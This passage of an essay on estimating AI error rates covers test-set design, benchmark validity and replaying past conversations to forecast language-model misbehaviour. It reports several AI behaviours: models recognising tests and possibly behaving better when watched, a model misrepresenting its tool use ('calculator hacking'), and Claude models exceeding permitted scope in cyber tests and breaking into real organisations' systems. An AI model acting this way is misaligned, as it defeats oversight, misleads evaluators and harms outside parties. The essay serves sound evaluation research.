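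These criteria are good for choosing between models, but they aren't enough for estimating an error rate. Suppose three detectors fail on 10%, 20% and 30% of real images of night rain, and on 5%, 10% and 15% of simulated ones. The real and simulated rates are perfectly correlated, but each simulated rate is half the real one. The second detector matches the one in the earlier example. If its makers used the simulated rate, reweighting would give an overall error rate of 2.2% instead of 2.5%.

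A model may give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested this with street scenes that existed in both forms. For each image, they looked for a small change that would noticeably shift the model's output and recorded which pixels had to change. They compared the maps of these pixels for the real and simulated images. For example, a steering model might choose the same angle for both images while relying on the edge of the lane in the real one and an oddity in the sky in the simulated one.

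Safaei and colleagues tested three perception models on images from ten generators. The realism of the images and the agreement between a model's outputs on generated images and photographs were at best weakly related to whether the model relied on the same parts of the scene in both. They limit this finding to their own benchmark. It matters for filling gaps because developers check a simulator on scenes that they also have as photographs, then use it for scenes that they don't. If the model reached the right answers for different reasons on the simulated versions of the photographed scenes, its results on the other scenes are less trustworthy.

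A simulator can also hide a fault if developers use it for both training and testing. Hawkins and colleagues describe training data in which the simulated samples contain more hazards than the real ones, because real hazards are hard to record. They warn that a model may fit flaws in the simulated images. New test images from the same simulator would have the same flaws, so such a model would do well on them.

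Simulated failures are therefore useful mainly as leads to check in the real world, and simulated passes are weaker evidence. This is a good reason to exclude simulated cases from the error rate unless real cases from the same cell confirm the result.

### One set for the estimate and another for the gaps

Developers can avoid most of these corrections by keeping two test sets. They draw one at random from the domain and use it only to estimate the error rate. The other, the directed set, contains cases they add to fill gaps, investigate failures or check that old problems haven't returned. They report its results cell by cell and never average them into the error rate estimate.

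The directed set can include cases chosen to investigate failures as well as to fill gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a car's stopping distance. It behaves safely at all but three of the evenly spaced test points, so the testers collect more data around those three to find out where it becomes unsafe. The resulting set is useful for this because it is unrepresentative, with extra points concentrated near the failures.

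Each set can detect changes that the other would miss. Suppose the developers reduce the detector's error rate in night rain from 20% to 10%. A directed set of 300 images will usually reveal the improvement. The overall rate falls only from 2.5% to 2.2%, and two independent random samples would need about 40,000 images each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But if the same update raises the error rate on dry days from 1% to 2%, that increase will add 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate, and a directed set of rainy nights will contain none of the affected images.

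#### What retraining does to each set

If developers add the 60 failed images of night rain to the training data, the next version of the detector may get all 60 right because it was trained on them. Those images can no longer show whether the detector has improved on rainy nights, so the developers need new images from other drives to test that.

The random set remains valid as long as neither its cases nor near copies of them enter the training data. Its independence also weakens if developers use its failures to decide what to fix, as with any repeated use of a test set. This limits the labelling saved by methods such as *DeepSample*. Guerriero and colleagues note that developers can use the same labelled cases to estimate accuracy and to improve the next release. Developers who do both need a fresh sample to estimate the accuracy of that release.

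A directed set can also exaggerate progress even if the model is not retrained on its cases. Software developers usually keep every test that once failed, in case the bug comes back. Suppose the detector gets 60 of 300 night-rain images wrong, and its makers keep only those 60. A new version fails on 45 of them and on 15 of the 240 images that the old version got right. It still makes 60 errors on the full 300, so its overall error rate is unchanged, but its error rate on the 60 kept images has fallen from 100% to 75%. Developers should therefore also keep the cases that the model passed.

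### When to stop adding cases

Stefani and colleagues stop adding cases when every required combination contains at least one. A rule based on precision is more informative, but the number of images it requires rises quickly. With 300 images of night rain, the makers have a standard error of 2.3 points. They need 400 images to reduce it to 2 points and 1,600 to reduce it to 1 point.

Testers should decide how many cases to add before they see the results. Suppose a model's error rate is exactly at the permitted limit, and the testers add cases in ten equal batches. After each batch they run a significance test at the 5% level, and they stop as soon as the model passes. The model then has about a 17% chance of passing by luck, compared with about 5% if they had tested only once.

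Testers also want to know how much of the domain they haven't seen. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives a simple estimate from a random sample. If $f_1$ is the number of cells that contain exactly one case, the probability that the next case will fall in a cell with no cases is roughly

$$\hat u=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that the expected number of cells with exactly one case is $\sum_c n\,q_c(1-q_c)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_c q_c(1-q_c)^{n-1}$, which is the average share of the domain still unseen after $n-1$ random cases.

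Suppose the makers divide the domain into a few hundred finer cells, and 40 of these contain exactly one of their 1,000 random images. An estimated 4% of driving then takes place in conditions missing from the sample. If they expand the sample to 10,000 random images and 25 cells contain exactly one, the estimate falls to 0.25%. Even if the detector failed every time in the unseen conditions, its error rate would rise by only about 0.25 percentage points.

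That may be good enough for a detector with an error rate of 2.5%, but not for one that must fail only rarely. The runway detector of Durand and colleagues is allowed to miss only one runway in 10,000. In a sample of 10,000 approaches, one cell with exactly one case already makes the estimated unseen share as large as the whole permitted failure rate.

The estimate works only for randomly sampled cases, which is another reason to keep the two sets apart. If testers add one image to each of 50 empty cells, 90 of the 1,050 images are the only ones in their cells, and the estimate rises from 4% to 8.6% even though coverage has improved. If they instead add a second image to each of the 40 cells that had only one, the estimate drops to zero without any new cells being covered.

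Neither the estimate nor the gap-filling loop can account for a factor that nobody listed. For example, the detector might fail when the lens is dirty, but the domain description might not mention dirt. Every cell could then contain hundreds of images, all taken with a clean lens, and the list of missing combinations would be empty. Simulation makes this more likely, because a simulator shows dirt on the lens only if someone has programmed it to.

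Developers can discover such a factor by looking for what failures in random field data have in common. Hawkins and colleagues describe a team that finds a higher failure rate in bright sunlight and then collects more images taken in those conditions. Once the makers of the pedestrian detector add lens dirt to their list, the four cells become eight. They have to check all their existing images for dirt, and if every lens was clean, their coverage falls from 100% to 50%.

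## General-purpose models, whose domain of use is not written down

The makers of the pedestrian detector have a list of conditions, so they can add lens dirt to it. Companies that release general-purpose language models usually have no such list. People use these models to check contracts, write poems and fix programs, and the companies learn about many of these uses only afterwards. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, also change their own surroundings as they work.

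Without an ODD or an operational profile, there are no cells to average error rates over and no weights for the average. "The error rate of this language model" is then as vague as the failure rate of Nessler's knife when the vegetables and kitchens are unspecified. Developers have mostly reported scores on benchmarks named after an ability or a behaviour, such as reasoning or harmlessness, and readers treat the name as if it described a domain.

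### What a benchmark score is evidence of

Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They say that a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well the designers of language-model benchmarks establish construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 papers.

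The reviewers separated each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about using its score as a measure of logical reasoning.

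| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Chose all items that way | 7.0% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned phenomena whose meaning people dispute.

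If only a random sample can support a claim about a population, the important figure is the 7%, or about 31 benchmarks. Even their designers sampled from sets of tasks they had defined themselves, which may be nothing like what users ask for. Bean and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with other ways of choosing tasks. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

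The review has limitations. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer for about 76% of the papers. The review omits benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Its counts also describe what designers reported. A benchmark with no stated justification may still predict real behaviour quite well, and finding out requires comparing its predictions with that behaviour.

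### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers of an updated chatbot have something that the makers of a new product lack, which is a record of what people asked the previous version. OpenAI researchers described in June 2026 how to use it (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Their procedure is simple:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
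2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add them to the list of known ones.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each kind on the list. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

If $D_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of conversations with the old model and $D_{\text{new}}$ the distribution with its successor, the forecast estimates the first of these two rates, while users will experience the second:

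$$\Pr_{h\sim D_{\text{old}}}(\text{new model misbehaves after } h)\qquad\qquad \Pr_{h\sim D_{\text{new}}}(\text{new model misbehaves after } h)$$

Conversation logs from an earlier model provide the reference population, and a rule for sampling them replaces the written operational design domain, so nobody has to describe the test or deployment distribution in words. The rate measured on the test set matches the rate in deployment if people use the new model much as they used the earlier one.

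Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of a tool, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcome. They compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which also came from real users but were chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times, which is about chance. Using prompts from real users therefore isn't enough if the prompts were chosen for their difficulty.

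Predicting the size of the rates was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a forecaster who copied the previous release's rates would probably also get a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are thousands of times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, copying did about as well as replay overall. Replay was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and the planned statistical test gave no evidence that it was better. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody knows before the release which categories will have them.

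The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the replay set-up. The set-up explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

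An accurate test set-up is much harder to build for agents. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and servers that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair of continuations, one real and one imitated. It wrongly picked the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had it, which is about what guessing would give. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions this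 way also gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. However, the sessions all came from employees of one company, and the researchers used only those for which they had the complete code.

#### Prompts that outsiders can use

Only the developer has the private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in each, and compared the results with rates from private logs.

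The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore correspond to a real rate of anywhere from about 1 to 110. The forecasts are too imprecise to check a numerical limit, but they can separate common failures from very rare ones. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, the average rank correlation with the ranking from real use was 0.57.

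WildChat worked poorly for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. The errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 11 models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks or because common faults, such as making things up, dominate both scores. In the second case, a Petri score would not be a reliable measure of rare, serious misbehaviour.

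### What old conversations leave out

Replaying old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave gives zero weight to any use that appears only after release. Suppose the model misbehaves in 0.1% of the kinds of conversation people already have, so the forecast is 0.1%. After release, people can also connect the model to their bank accounts, and it misbehaves in 2% of the conversations that involve this new use. If those make up 5% of all conversations, the overall rate is 0.195%, almost twice the forecast. Replaying more old conversations wouldn't correct this error, because none of them include the new use.

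Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against assuming that their results hold after a sudden change in what models can do. Use can also drift without such a change. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. Their sample also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of data sharing. Because the new model writes only one reply, the method can't show how users would respond to it.

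As with the zero-failure bound, a sample of conversations can easily contain no examples of a very rare failure. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. OpenAI considers traditional evaluations better for rare but severe risks. These evaluations can provoke a failure, but can't show how often it would happen in use.

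### Writing a domain for one deployment

A company that uses a general model for one job can write down a domain even if the model's developer can't. For example, an airline that wants a chatbot to answer questions about baggage can define the questions it should handle, the languages, and the documents it may consult. The airline can then draw past customer messages at random, have staff label the correct answers, and test the model together with the airline's instructions and documents. This follows the method that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors use for narrower systems.

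Customers won't necessarily keep to the written domain. Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of baggage questions wrong and 30% of all others, and other questions make up 3% of messages, so its overall error rate is 2.8%. Once customers notice that it will also discuss refunds and visas, the share of other questions might rise to 15% and the error rate to 6.2%. A filter that refuses 90% of those questions would bring wrong answers back down to about 2.2% of all messages, as long as it let the baggage questions through. The written domain is therefore most useful if the airline also enforces it.

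Self-driving taxis show what enforcing a domain of use can achieve. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) contrasts language-model agents with Waymo, which at first limited its cars to an area of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. That figure compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, so it doesn't show how well tests in the original area predicted safety elsewhere. A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee consistent performance either. Epic's model only predicted sepsis, but its performance ranged from worse than guessing to good, depending on the hospital.

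### When a model can tell a test from real use

A language model, unlike a bridge, may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests a test. If it does, its test score no longer describes its behaviour in use, even if the test covers the right topics in the right proportions.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $a$ when it takes a conversation for a test and at a rate $b$ when it takes it for real. If it takes a share $d$ of the test cases and a share $d'$ of real conversations for tests, and nothing else differs, then

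$$\text{rate in use}-\text{rate in the test}=(d-d')(b-a)$$

The test is accurate if the model behaves the same whether or not it classifies an input as a likely test, or if it makes that classification equally often in testing and in deployment. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't change either condition.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether a finished conversation was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the answer.

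| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Model writes that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay of real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

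The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In an extreme case, a model might misbehave in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real and never in those it thinks are tests. If it recognised tests as well as the separate copy did, the scheming tests would show a misbehaviour rate of 0.0001%, while the rate in use would be 0.95%. Replay would match the rate in use to two decimal places.

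The extreme case may exaggerate the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it unasked. The written reasoning may understate it, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The evidence for replay is also incomplete. GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations in this comparison, but in a real forecast an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a new model might notice that they aren't its own.

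Good results are also hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models did better because of their training or because they recognised the test. Either would lower the failure count.

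The opposite mistake is also possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed one of the four cases because it overlooked some records of tests with internet access.

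### An outside review of a claim about deployment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report is structured like a safety case, with numbered claims that support one another. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another, based partly on alignment tests, is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and safeguards that would limit the harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

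METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

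That last doubt matters most for the value of the tests. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a model is safe, and a safe model would pass the alignment tests 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail them 95% of the time, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to 99.4%. If a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time, because it recognises the tests or because they don't cover the situations where it is dangerous, a pass raises that confidence only to 91.4%, so even a high score is nearly worthless as evidence of safety.

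An argument from limited capability also has to be made again for every stronger model, and it doesn't show how the model would behave if it could do more.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

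METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk.

### Whether to require a written domain

The best argument for requiring a written domain is that outsiders need a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She also complains that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A written domain would at least specify which uses a claim covers. Testers could sample from it, and buyers could see whether their use falls within it. After an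 accident, investigators could determine whether the company had tested the model for that kind of use.

However, people buy general-purpose models largely for uses that nobody planned. A developer who has to list them all could write "answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer", which excludes almost nothing and gives testers nothing to sample from. A strict list would rule out harmless uses, and users would often ignore it, as people who want to misuse the model certainly would. Ryan and McDermid's objection to domains written in human terms also applies here. With replay, developers can also forecast some behaviour without a written domain.

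But replay needs a description too, at least of which conversations the developer sampled, from which months, and which users it left out. Requiring developers to publish this description, along with their forecasts and the rates they later observed, would add little work and give outsiders numbers to check. This requirement seems more sensible for a general-purpose model than a list of permitted uses.

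The case for writing down the full domain is much stronger when a company uses the model for a specific purpose that can seriously hurt people. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records knows who its patients are and what the summaries are for, so it can write down the domain and sample from it. The EU's AI Act already ties test data for high-risk systems to their intended purpose. Agents with broad access to a company's computers are harder to handle. They can do serious damage, but their owners want them because nobody has to specify the tasks in advance. For these agents, the enforceable part of the domain may be a list of what they can access, such as particular files, accounts and networks. Enforcing that list limits the damage but does not make an agent's error rate any easier to predict.
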